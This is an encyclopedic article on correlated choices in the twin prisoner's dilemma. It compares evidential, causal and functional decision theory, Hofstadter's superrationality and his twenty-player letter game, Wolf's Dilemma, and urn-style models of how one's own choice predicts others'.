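# Correlated choices among similar agents, and whether an agent can break the correlation

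## What it means for choices to be correlated, and to break the correlation

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Two players in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. They play once, cannot communicate, and care only about their own winnings. Unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players are exact or near copies of each other, and both know it. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a dilemma between twins in 1969. The payoffs below, in dollars, come from the prisoner's dilemma in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his magazine columns.

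| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | player 0, twin 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, twin 0 | 1 each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the twin does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. Game theorists therefore say that defection dominates cooperation. But if both players follow this reasoning, each earns 1 when each could have earned 3. Against a copy, whatever leads a player to cooperate is probably leading the copy to cooperate too, so her choice is evidence about the copy's.

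How strong that evidence is, and whether it should affect what she does, have long been disputed. A less familiar question is whether she can break the correlation. Even if she accepts that the two choices are correlated, she has a motive to try, because a player gets the highest payoff, 5, only by defecting while her twin cooperates.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility: they weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world conditional on the act. If an act A leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, its evidential expected utility is

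U(O₁) · P(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) · P(Sₙ | A).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. In causal decision theory (CDT), an act can change the probabilities only of things it can influence. The agent can't influence her twin's choice, so its probability stays the same whichever act she considers, and CDT uses P(Sᵢ) in place of P(Sᵢ | A). *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes the two theories as using different kinds of "if". Under EDT, the agent considers what the world is probably like if she does A. Under CDT, she holds fixed everything that A can't influence and considers what would follow if she did A.

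Let r be the player's probability that the twin chooses as she does, and suppose r is the same whether she cooperates or defects. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability r and otherwise nothing, so her expected payoff is 3r. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability r and 5 with probability 1 − r, so her expected payoff is 5 − 4r. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 3r exceeds 5 − 4r, which happens when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against a perfect copy, r is 1, so she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

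For CDT, let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. This calculation doesn't depend on r, so an agent that follows CDT defects at every r, even against a perfect copy.

The figure of 5/7 applies only to these payoffs. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version in prison years: 5 each if both confess, 1 each if both stay silent, and 0 for a lone confessor whose partner gets 8. A player who is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does can expect 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses. By EDT, she should stay silent at any confidence above two thirds. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) uses far more lopsided stakes. A player who defects gets a thousand dollars,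 and one who doesn't gives the other a million. EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the player thinks it more than 50.05 per cent likely, averaged over her two acts, that the other will choose alike. Lewis pointed out that a very poor replica could meet that threshold.

Using a single number r simplifies matters by treating a player's cooperation and her defection as equally informative about the other player's choice, which they need not be. The evidential correlation between two agents is a more general measure. It is the probability that the other agent does something given that the player does it, minus the probability that the other does it given that the player does not. When r is the same for both acts, the correlation is 2r − 1, so it is zero when r is one half, and the threshold of 5/7 corresponds to a correlation of 3/7, or about 0.43. When the acts are not equally informative,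 the correlation needed to make cooperation worthwhile in Hofstadter's game is between 1/3 and 1/2, and it is lowest when the other player is certain to defect if she defects.

Lewis sided with CDT. He argued that a player who defects is better off than if she had cooperated, because her choice does not affect whether the other player defects. This holds no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are that they will choose alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* agrees that cooperating with a psychological twin is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce it.

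Carlsmith's reply relies on perfect deterministic copies that receive identical inputs. Such copies cannot choose differently, so an argument that holds the twin's choice fixed while varying one's own relies on outcomes that cannot happen. In his version, cooperating sends a million dollars to the other player. Suppose a follower of CDT is 99 per cent sure that her copy will defect. She values cooperating at $10,000, although she would certainly receive a million if she cooperated. The argument is strongest for exact copies. Carlsmith thinks it also applies to imperfect copies to the extent that their choices are correlated, but imperfect copies can choose differently, and a defender of CDT can point to those outcomes.

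The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, and Lewis's main claim was that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of that problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In the twin case, the twin serves as the predictor. Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and Schwarz sees no consensus in sight.

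### How choices correlate without influence

Neither twin affects the other, so the correlation must have some other source, which is sometimes a common cause. Schwarz recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene disposes people to both. Suppose a smoker believes this and puts her chance of cancer at 80 per cent if she smokes and 20 per cent if she does not. If she values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, the evidential expected utility of smoking is −7 and that of abstaining is −2. Under EDT she should therefore give up smoking, even though she is sure it does her no harm. Schwarz finds this odd, and cases like it are a standard objection to EDT.

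With twins, the source of the correlation is closer to the choice itself, because both twins go through the same reasoning. Hofstadter gives the example of a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13. They both write down 39 without communicating. Once the girl has worked out the answer, she knows what the boy will have written if he is competent. Hofstadter built his case for superrationality on this, the idea that equally rational players in a symmetric game will all reach the same answer and should therefore pick the one that is best if everybody picks it. The twins don't have to be physical duplicates. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version from a paper on functional decision theory, a later rival to both EDT and CDT, in which the twins know only that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

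In both kinds of case, the strength of the correlation depends on what the observer already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias, whose first toss is evidence about its second without influencing it. Suppose the coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and an observer finds the two equally likely. She should put the chance of heads on the second toss at 82 per cent if the first lands heads, and at 18 per cent if it lands tails. The correlation between the tosses is 0.64 for her, but zero for the coin's maker, who knows its bias and so learns nothing about the second toss from the first.

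Lewis measured a replica's reliability by the agent's conditional degrees of belief. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) extends this idea to a whole game using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint belief about what all the players do, under which every player's actions have the highest expected utility conditional on being taken. Mutual cooperation is one such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept in game theory, treats the players' choices as independent, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

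Such beliefs can be mistaken. A player might face a machine that always cooperates, mistake it for her twin, and cooperate because she fears it will defect if she does. Given her beliefs, cooperating is the right choice under EDT, but the mistake costs her 2 dollars.

### Acts, policies and three senses of "decorrelate"

A player who wants to escape the link with her twin might want to act differently from the twin, to make her act weaker evidence about the twin's, or to follow a different policy. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, possibly with stated probabilities, and an act is what the rule yields on one occasion. Only weakening the evidence is decorrelation in the strict sense, and it can happen without a different act or a different policy.

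Suppose both twins reason their way to the same policy: each tosses her own fair coin, cooperates on heads and defects on tails. Whether a twin cooperates or defects, she should put the chance that the other cooperates at one half. The evidential correlation between their acts is therefore zero, even though they follow the same policy and do the same thing half the time.

The twins' policies remain correlated. If one twin settled on a coin with a greater chance of heads, that would be evidence that the other had done so too. Hofstadter assumes this in his treatment of randomizing players. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each gets 3 with probability p², 5 with probability p(1 − p), 1 with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise nothing, so the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p². This rises from 1 when p is 0, through 2.25 for a fair coin, to 3 when p is 1. If they must share a policy,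 certain cooperation is therefore the best one, and tossing fair coins costs each of them 75 cents. But if a player held her twin's probability of cooperating fixed at q, her own expected payoff would be 1 + 4q − p(1 + q). This falls as p rises, so she would never cooperate.

Agents who always act in opposite ways can still be correlated. Suppose one twin wears a red hat and the other a blue one, and they share a rule that is either "red cooperates and blue defects" or the reverse. Neither knows which rule it is until she finds herself acting on it. The twins always act differently, but each can infer the other's act from her own with certainty. Their evidential correlation is −1, which is as strong as the +1 between perfect copies.

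Agents with different policies can still make correlated choices. Suppose two players judge arguments in the same way, but one cooperates only if she finds the case for cooperation overwhelming, while the other cooperates if he finds it at least good. She will cooperate less often than he does, but whenever she cooperates, she can be sure that he does too.

### The reference class

Few agents have exact copies, so the practical importance of correlated choices depends on who else is similar enough. A decision-maker's reference class is the set of agents similar enough to her that her choice is evidence about theirs. The size of this class can determine what she should do. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a game in which each of twenty participants can either add 2 dollars to everyone else's payoff or add 5 to her own. Suppose that,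 for one participant, some of the other nineteen are certain to choose as she does and the rest choose independently of her. If two are certain to match her choice, giving is associated with a gain of 4 dollars for her, less than the 5 she gives up. If three are, the gain is 6 dollars, and according to EDT she should give.

People disagree about how wide the class is because they disagree about what kind of similarity matters. In one version of Oesterheld's story, the organizer assures the participants that they are all highly rational. In the other, the organizer assures them that they think alike about odd problems of this sort. Common rationality would make the class very wide, but only if there is a single rational answer, which is hard to take for granted given the dispute between EDT and CDT. Similar thinking doesn't require that assumption. It also includes agents that common rationality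 excludes, since, as Lewis noted, two people may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality.

Similarity also comes in degrees and varies from one decision to the next. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, starts with an exact copy of the player, then considers a copy who differs only in the colour of her shoes, then agents less and less like the player. The shoes should hardly matter, but the correlation weakens as the differences affect the agents' reasoning. The explainer treats correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. Two people might approach the prisoner's dilemma identically but choose their dinners in unrelated ways. On this view, a list of similar agents also needs to specify the decision in which they are similar.

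Even perfect copies can choose differently if they receive different information. Carlsmith imagines a player who learns from a light that her copy has already chosen, while the copy saw no such light. Some people, he observes, decide they might as well defect once they know the other choice is already made. If the player is one of them, her choice after seeing the light may be poor evidence of what her copy chose without it. Carlsmith leaves open how much of the correlation remains.

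## Hofstadter's argument that rational players choose alike

Hofstadter published his argument in his June 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He meant it to work among strangers, as long as they are rational and rely on one another to be rational. It starts from the two schoolchildren and their division problem. Hofstadter claimed that valid reasoning is as universal as arithmetic. If an argument convinced one ideally rational thinker but not another, accepting it would be a matter of taste. So if reasoning alone leads one player to an answer in the prisoner's dilemma, it leads every rational player in the same position to that answer, and they all cooperate or all defect. Each is better off if all cooperate than if all defect, so each should cooperate.

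Hofstadter admitted that "if I cooperate, everyone will" sounds like a belief in magic, but he attributed this to the idea that the players are choosing. A girl and a boy at school who divide 507 by 13 calculate the answer rather than choose it. Before the girl has finished, she can already say that if she gets 49, the boy will too, and likewise for 39. Hofstadter similarly claimed that if reasoning leads one player to cooperate, and she reasons as the others do, it will lead them to cooperate as well.

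On this view, no player can defect while the others cooperate. Suppose a player sees the case for cooperating, expects the others to see it too, and decides to defect to get the highest payoff. If that decision is rational, the others will make it too. The more compelling she finds her reason for defecting, the more confident she should be that the others find it compelling.

Hofstadter illustrated this with a story about two concerts on the same evening. A music lover is set on Concert A but curious about a violinist in Concert B. His friend Jane has almost exactly his taste, so her report on Concert B would be nearly as good as hearing it himself. But because she shares his taste, she will go to Concert A. If her taste differs enough that she goes to Concert B, he has less reason to trust her report. Hofstadter concluded that a player who defects in the hope that similar players will cooperate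 undermines her own reason for defecting.

The comparison is inexact because Jane's report loses its value if she is unlike her friend, whereas a defector gets $5 from a cooperating opponent however different the two are. Similarity makes that outcome unlikely but no less attractive. The story therefore supports the claim that a player shouldn't expect to undercut people like her, but she can still coherently wish that she could.

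Hofstadter added that besides being rational, each player must rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on without end. He called such players superrational. He thought they could avoid the infinite regress by noticing that their situation is symmetric and asking which answer is best if everyone gives it.

### The letter to twenty friends

Before the column appeared, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play a game for real money, paid by *Scientific American*. Each was to telephone him on the day the letter arrived and answer "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect, without consulting anyone. That answer would count as the player's move against each of the other nineteen, with the same payoffs of $3, $0, $5 and $1 used earlier. Each player would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would get $95 and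 leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter asked the players to maximize their own winnings and not to care about beating anyone. He also told them that they were all very bright, and about equally bright.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Several defectors gave versions of the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Martin Gardner complained of an endless regress of guesses about other people's guesses, and defected with regret. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reported had not followed his argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge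 than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest to what Hofstadter had in mind. He noticed that he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and accurately estimated that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence of what the others would do.

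The result is little evidence about whether the argument is valid, since people can fail to see a valid argument. It does count against applying the argument to a group like this one, because bright people who had read the same letter disagreed, and those who agreed often had different reasons. Hofstadter partly blamed the letter, and wished he had included a paragraph telling the players that everyone was to rely on reasoning alone. The sample was also small, and Dennett and Brenner were plainly playing for something besides money.

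Hofstadter later pointed out that the defectors, who received $43 each, would have done better if everyone had cooperated, when each would have received $57. But a defector who had switched alone would have received $18, and a cooperator who had switched alone would have received $39. The winnings therefore favour cooperating if the players' choices move together and defecting if they don't.

EDT could recommend that a player cooperate even if only some of the nineteen others thought as she did. Suppose k of them were certain to choose as she did and that, whatever she chose, c of the rest would cooperate and the others would defect. She could then expect 3(k + c) dollars if she cooperated and 19 + 4c if she defected, so EDT would recommend cooperating when 3k exceeded 19 + c. She would need at least seven players to match her if none of the rest cooperated, and at least ten if all of them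 did. Nobody Hofstadter quoted had reasoned superrationally, so a superrational player in that group might well have had no one to match her. Given six other cooperators, cooperating would then have cost her $25.

### The sealed envelopes

Sidney Nagel told Hofstadter that he had lost sleep over the game. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's answer, and whatever the others answered, he would get more by defecting. Hofstadter illustrated this objection by imagining the others' answers in opaque envelopes on the table, where a player knows her choice can't change them.

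Hofstadter replied by imagining another pile of envelopes, this time holding other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. A person is about to seal her answer of 49 when she checks her work and changes it to 39. She now thinks the other answers were 39 all along, and doesn't imagine that her correction changed them. Hofstadter held that a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should revise her view of the other players' sealed answers in the same way.

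The envelopes make the objection more intuitive but no stronger. In the postscript to his letter, Hofstadter asked the players to imagine that everyone else had answered a week earlier, and then to imagine learning, after they had replied, that the others were answering that day. He asked whether they would want to change their answers. Lewis saw no reason why timing should matter. In his treatment of Newcomb's problem, the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent has no effect on it. The timing of the two prisoners' choices is likewise irrelevant, as long as neither affects the other's choice.

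Hofstadter's reply therefore refutes the charge that he believed in backward causation, but Lewis had never relied on that charge. Lewis granted that people who cooperate are justified in expecting like-minded partners to cooperate too, and he still recommended defecting. So the two men could disagree about what to do even if they agreed entirely about what the envelopes probably contain.

Lewis was answering philosophers who had already argued for cooperation from the players' similarity. One was Lawrence Davis, who argued in 1977 about partners who are alike because both are rational. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes his argument as an attempt to show that, under certain conditions, cooperating is the rational choice in a single game. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green discussed such symmetry arguments in a 1997 paper. In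 the general form of these arguments, two players know that both are rational, so each knows that the other will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. An online restatement, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, extends the argument to players with limited reasoning power, provided that the limits are very high and that the players' aims and abilities are common knowledge.

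A defender of dominance can accept nearly all of this. She agrees that rational players act alike, but holds that they both defect. The players can know that their choices will match without knowing whether both will cooperate or both will defect. To get from "we will act alike" to "I should cooperate", a player must also judge each of her acts by what the other player does in the case where she performs it, which is a method that EDT prescribes and CDT rules out.

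The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this inference the fallacy of the twins. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015) he traces it to his mother, who used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. As a boy he silently replied, "I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds the same mistake in Spinoza, who held that if reason recommended treachery to one man, it would recommend treachery to all, and in Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Binmore regards the standard argument for defecting as trivially correct. He suspects that people resist it because in many ordinary situations the fact that everybody is doing something is a good reason to do it too.

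Binmore's boyhood reply to his mother, "I am just me", works well against her because she was asking about something that wasn't going to happen. His misbehaviour gave him little reason to expect everyone else to misbehave. Hofstadter, however, predicts that the others will in fact do what the player does. If he is right, the reply doesn't answer him, and Binmore has to argue instead, as Lewis does, that the player's choice has no effect on the others' choices.

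The argument's appeal may also have a psychological explanation. In *Symmetry and the Illusion of Control*, Goldberg, Markóczy and Zahn attribute "what if everyone acted that way" reasoning to people's tendencies to assume that others will behave as they do and to overestimate their own control over events. Together these tendencies can produce odd causal beliefs, such as that an effect can come before its cause. They may well explain some of the cooperation seen in real games, but they don't refute Hofstadter, who assumed similarity and explicitly rejected the claim to control.

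Leslie (1991) claimed something close to control. He imagined a universe in two matching halves, with a double of him in the other half who could not fail to do whatever he did. If he wanted a bird killed in the other half, he needed only to throw a stone in the right way in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it is not true causation, but he thought it just as good for making sure that things get done. He also thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie's case depends on the double being unable to differ from him. Twenty friends reading a letter can choose differently from one another, so the example offers little help with Hofstadter's game, whatever it proves about perfect doubles.

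The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last substantially revised in 2025) describes recent work that uses formal logics of conditionals to expose the assumptions behind each argument, though this work has not settled the dispute.

### Choosing what the shared reasoning concludes

Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic has a weak point. A schoolgirl doing a sum can't settle on 39 because she would like everyone to write 39, yet Hofstadter's player works out what reasoning requires by asking which answer she would like everyone to reach. A critic can say that this is backwards, because if reasoning requires defection, all rational players will defect, even though they would have done better if they all cooperated.

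Functional decision theory (FDT) turns this apparently backward step into an explicit rule. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed set of rules that takes in beliefs and goals and yields an act. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results. Two psychological twins compute the same function, so when one imagines it yielding "defect", she imagines both of them defecting. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000 if both defect and $1 million if both cooperate, so she cooperates. She takes herself to be settling how the reasoning they both follow should end, and does not suppose that her act influences her twin's.

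EDT gives twins the same advice as FDT, but the two theories disagree when the correlation has some other source. In the smoking case described earlier, EDT recommends giving up smoking, while FDT recommends continuing, because the gene behind the correlation doesn't compute the smoker's decision function or contain a model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters subjunctive dependence, which holds between two systems when they compute the same function. For example, if two calculators are adding 6,288 and 1,048, someone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though either might malfunction. Similarly, imperfect copies are less tightly connected than perfect ones, but they are still connected.

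Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking what a follower of CDT would do if she could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, she would commit to taking only the opaque box, since this makes it likely that the predictor will put a million dollars inside. She would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because the commitment would not lower her risk of cancer. So the two cases differ even by her own standards. She can reply that a commitment made before the prediction causes the box to be full, while a choice made afterwards does not.

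FDT has its own difficulty, which is that it requires an agent to imagine mathematical falsehoods. If the function in fact yields "cooperate", then imagining that it yields "defect" is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 49. Philosophers have no agreed method for working out what else would be true if it were. The answer seems clear enough for exact twins, but it is much less clear how to apply FDT to Hofstadter's friends, who reached their answers by a dominance argument, a coin toss, a worry about reputation and a remark about the Brooklyn Bridge. If one of them had followed FDT, she would first have had to decide which of the others, if any, were running her reasoning.

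### Whether there is only one rational answer

Hofstadter said that if reasoning leads to an answer, every rational player will reach it, but he took for granted that there is one answer to reach. Some games have no unique answer. Suppose two players in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and each wins $10 if they name the same side. Both naming heads is as good as both naming tails, so a superrational player who looks for the answer that is best if everyone gives it will find two. Two players can therefore reason flawlessly and still name different sides. In other games, such as the Platonia dilemma discussed in a later section, every choice is bad for everyone if everyone makes it.

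Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is clearly better than mutual defection, a unique best shared outcome doesn't guarantee a unique rational choice. Some careful philosophers follow EDT and cooperate with their twins, while equally careful ones follow CDT and defect. If both theories are rational, two rational players can follow different theories, and one will cooperate while the other defects, which is an outcome Hofstadter ruled out. If only one theory is rational, his argument covers only the people who follow it. A player would then need to know which theory her opponent follows, and she can't infer that from being told that her opponent is very bright.

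Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialized in logic, thought that the game was a paradox with no rational solution. He said that nobody could know what the others would do, and therefore he would defect. Hofstadter was indignant that Wolf could say there was no rational answer and then say "therefore".

Wolf's position becomes more consistent if we suppose that reasoning leads to no single answer and that the players have nothing else in common. Their choices are then uncorrelated, so a player's choice gives her no evidence about anyone else's, and EDT recommends defection, as CDT does. But if every rational player reasons this way, they have all reached the same answer by reasoning. Their choices match, and Hofstadter can again ask which matching answer is best. The two friends argued at length, and neither persuaded the other.

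Even if there is no unique rational answer, the players' choices might be correlated, because the players might share habits of thought. Buresh's forecast relied on this. But this kind of correlation depends on who the players are, so its strength has to be estimated from evidence about them and can't be derived from the definition of rationality.

### Wolf's Dilemma

When Hofstadter kept pressing him, Wolf came up with another game. Twenty people who left the same school in the same year sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. They have ten minutes to think, and then a light goes on for ten seconds, during which each may push the button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If even one person pushes, those who didn't push get nothing.

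Hofstadter said at once that he would hold back. Wolf said he would push, even if the other nineteen were all logicians. This astonished Hofstadter, because the game lacks the temptation found in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player defects in the hope that the other will choose differently. In Wolf's game, nobody gains if the others choose differently, and a player pushes only because she fears that someone else will.

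Game theorists would class Wolf's Dilemma with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many-player versions become extreme when success requires everyone to cooperate. In Wolf's game, holding back is worth $1,000 multiplied by the chance that all nineteen others hold back, so it beats the certain $100 only if that chance exceeds one in ten. If the others choose independently of one another, that chance falls quickly as doubt about each of them grows.

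| Chance that each other player pushes | Chance that all 19 hold back | Expected payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | $826 |
| 5% | 38% | $377 |
| 10% | 14% | $135 |
| 12% | 9% | $88 |
| 20% | 1.4% | $14 |

Hofstadter worried about what happens when a player includes herself in the calculation. At first she thinks everyone should obviously hold back. Then she realizes that one of the twenty might hesitate, which makes her hesitate slightly too. If she is hesitating, the others probably are as well, and that is far worse than one person hesitating. Now somebody seems likely to push, so pushing looks sensible. She realizes that everyone else must be thinking this, and she pushes. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". He suspected that amiable, slow-witted people might collect their $1,000 while sharp logicians talked themselves out of it, because the logicians would see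 sooner what there was to fear.

Hofstadter thought the tiniest doubt could set off the slide, but the arithmetic suggests it takes more than that. In the table, players break even when each of the others has about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. Below that, players who care only about their expected winnings should still hold back, and if they know this about one another, their doubts should shrink. The slide requires a larger initial doubt, players who dislike risk, or players who keep growing more worried without checking the odds.

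Hofstadter also devised a grimmer version that leaves much more room for doubt. Each player who pushes has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If N players hold back, each of them has a 1 in N² chance of dying, or 1 in 400 if all twenty hold back. A player does better by holding back as long as at least three others do, so she can doubt most of the group and still refrain. Hofstadter nevertheless expected many people to push, because each player's safety depends on guesses about what the others are guessing.

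In the slide in Wolf's original game, the player also applies the correlation between players selectively. She takes her own wavering as evidence that the others are wavering, but she doesn't take her final decision as evidence of how they will decide. Hofstadter had accused Buresh of the same thing. If the other nineteen were certain to decide as she does, she could safely hold back however much she had wavered. The remaining danger would come from people whose choices she can infer little about from her own, such as someone who pushes out of carelessness or spite. Wolf's own reason for pushing was close to this. He expected enough "flakiness" among nineteen people that he preferred not to depend on all of them.

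## How much one person's choice reveals about others

An exact copy of the player is certain to choose as she does, while a stranger's choice may be unrelated to hers. Most of the people she might face fall between these cases, and a simple statistical model can quantify how much her choice reveals about theirs. Suppose that she and her partner come from the same reference class, but she doesn't know what share of that class cooperates. She treats her own choice as one random draw from the class and her partner's as another. If she cooperates, that is some evidence that cooperators are common, and therefore that her partner is one.

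One person's choice is evidence about other people's choices in the same way that one chip drawn from an urn is evidence about the remaining chips. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, describe an urn of 100 red and blue chips in which every mixture, from all red to all blue, is equally likely. Before anyone draws, the chance of blue is one half. Drawing a blue chip rules out the all-red mixture and makes the mostly blue ones more probable, so the chance that the next chip is blue rises to two thirds. After n draws from a large urn, k of them blue, the chance that the next chip is blue is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A second blue chip in a row therefore raises the chance to three quarters and a third raises it to four fifths, so the first chip changes the estimate most.

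A player may think some shares of cooperators are more likely than others. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown share with beta distributions, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. The symmetric curves, which favor neither cooperation nor defection, have a single parameter, a. At a = 1, every share is equally likely. If a is smaller, the probability is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the player expects nearly everyone to cooperate or nearly everyone to defect, but doesn't know which. If a is larger, the probability is concentrated around one half, so she expects the class to split roughly evenly.

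The chance that both players cooperate is the average, over her beliefs, of the share squared. Dividing that by one half, her own chance of cooperating before she has decided, gives the chance that her partner cooperates if she does:

P(partner cooperates | she cooperates) = (a + 1)/(2a + 1)

P(partner cooperates | she defects) = a/(2a + 1)

The difference between them, 1/(2a + 1), is the evidential correlation. Her partner is equally likely to match her choice whether she cooperates or defects, and the probability of a match, r, is now (a + 1)/(2a + 1). Her expected payoffs in Hofstadter's game are therefore again 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting.

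| a | What she expects of the class | Chance that her partner matches her | Evidential correlation | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost everyone acts alike | 0.92 | 0.83 | $2.75 | $1.33 |
| 1/2 | Large majorities are likely | 0.75 | 0.50 | $2.25 | $2.00 |
| 2/3 | Large majorities are somewhat likely | 0.71 | 0.43 | $2.14 | $2.14 |
| 1 | Every share is equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | $2.00 | $2.33 |
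| 5 | The class is split fairly evenly | 0.55 | 0.09 | $1.64 | $2.82 |

Under EDT, a player should cooperate only if a is below 2/3. A player who starts out thinking every share equally likely should therefore defect, even though she thinks her partner is twice as likely to match her choice as not.

One person's choice is stronger evidence about other people's choices when people are expected to be alike. If a player knows that her class is unanimous but not which way it goes, she can infer from her own choice what everyone else will do. If she knows that exactly half of a large class cooperates, she learns from her choice which half she belongs to but nothing about her partner. In another of Krueger and Clement's examples, an urn is either 60 per cent blue or 60 per cent red, with even odds. Drawing a blue chip raises the chance that the urn is mostly blue from 50 to 60 per cent. But if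 the chip is put back, the chance that a second draw is blue rises only from 50 to 52 per cent, because the urn contains a near-even mix either way.

The cut-off of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. With Lewis's stakes, a thousand dollars against a million, EDT recommends giving the other player the million as long as a is below about 500. Just below that value, the player is about 95 per cent sure that between 47 and 53 per cent of the class would do the same. Her choice then gives her almost no evidence about the other player's choice, but still enough for EDT to recommend giving the million.

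EDT's advice also depends on how much cooperation she expects from the class. Suppose a pessimist expects one person in six to cooperate and an optimist expects five in six, both with a correlation of 0.4. The pessimist puts her partner's chance of cooperating at 50 per cent if she cooperates and 10 per cent if she defects, so she expects $1.50 from cooperating and $1.40 from defecting. For the optimist the chances are 90 and 50 per cent, so she expects $2.70 from cooperating and $3.00 from defecting. EDT therefore tells the pessimist to cooperate and the optimist to defect. The advice differs because defecting earns a player $2 more than cooperating if her partner cooperates, but only $1 more if her partner defects, so a player who expects more cooperation gives up more by cooperating herself.

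### What makes another person similar

The model takes the reference class as given. In practice, the player has to decide who belongs in it, and she could base this on people's values, situation, decision theory or way of reasoning.

Shared values alone are a poor guide to whether two people will choose alike. Two people who want the same party to win may disagree about whether voting is worth the trouble. Players who each want only their own winnings have different goals, but they can reason in exactly the same way. Being in the same situation matters more, because a person who cooperates with $5 at stake learns less about what her twin would do with $5,000 at stake than with $5. But even people in the same situation can choose differently, as Hofstadter's twenty friends did when they all received the same letter.

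A shared decision theory doesn't guarantee a match either. Two followers of EDT will choose differently in the standard game if one thinks a is 1/2 and the other thinks it is 1. Followers of CDT all defect, whatever they believe about one another. But a player who knows that her partner follows CDT already knows he will defect, so she learns nothing more from her own choice. A common theory makes her choice informative only while she is unsure what the theory will lead them both to do.

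*Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, an online essay, argues that people often coordinate through correlated thinking, without influencing one another. Its readers disagreed about the role of shared reasoning. One held that such arguments apply if and only if the other person follows the same decision procedure. Another compared most voters to rocks with the word "vote" painted on them. He thought they end up acting together without any reasoning in common.

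If one painter used the same word on every rock, an observer who reads one rock learns what is on the others, so the rocks' "choices" are correlated in the evidential sense. EDT counts that correlation like any other, but FDT does not, because the rocks don't share a computation. FDT therefore requires a common procedure, while for EDT a common upbringing or habit would be enough.

People seem to judge who is like them by group membership. Krueger and Clement summarize earlier work in which Krueger found that people generalized too much from themselves to the public at large and to their own sex, but not to the opposite sex. Sex is an odd basis for predicting how someone will reason about a prisoner's dilemma.

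### All superrational players, or only near copies

Hofstadter thought that a player's choice was evidence about the choices of all rational people who relied on others to be rational, however much they differed from her in other ways. On a narrower view, it is evidence only about the choices of people who reason in almost the same steps as she does.

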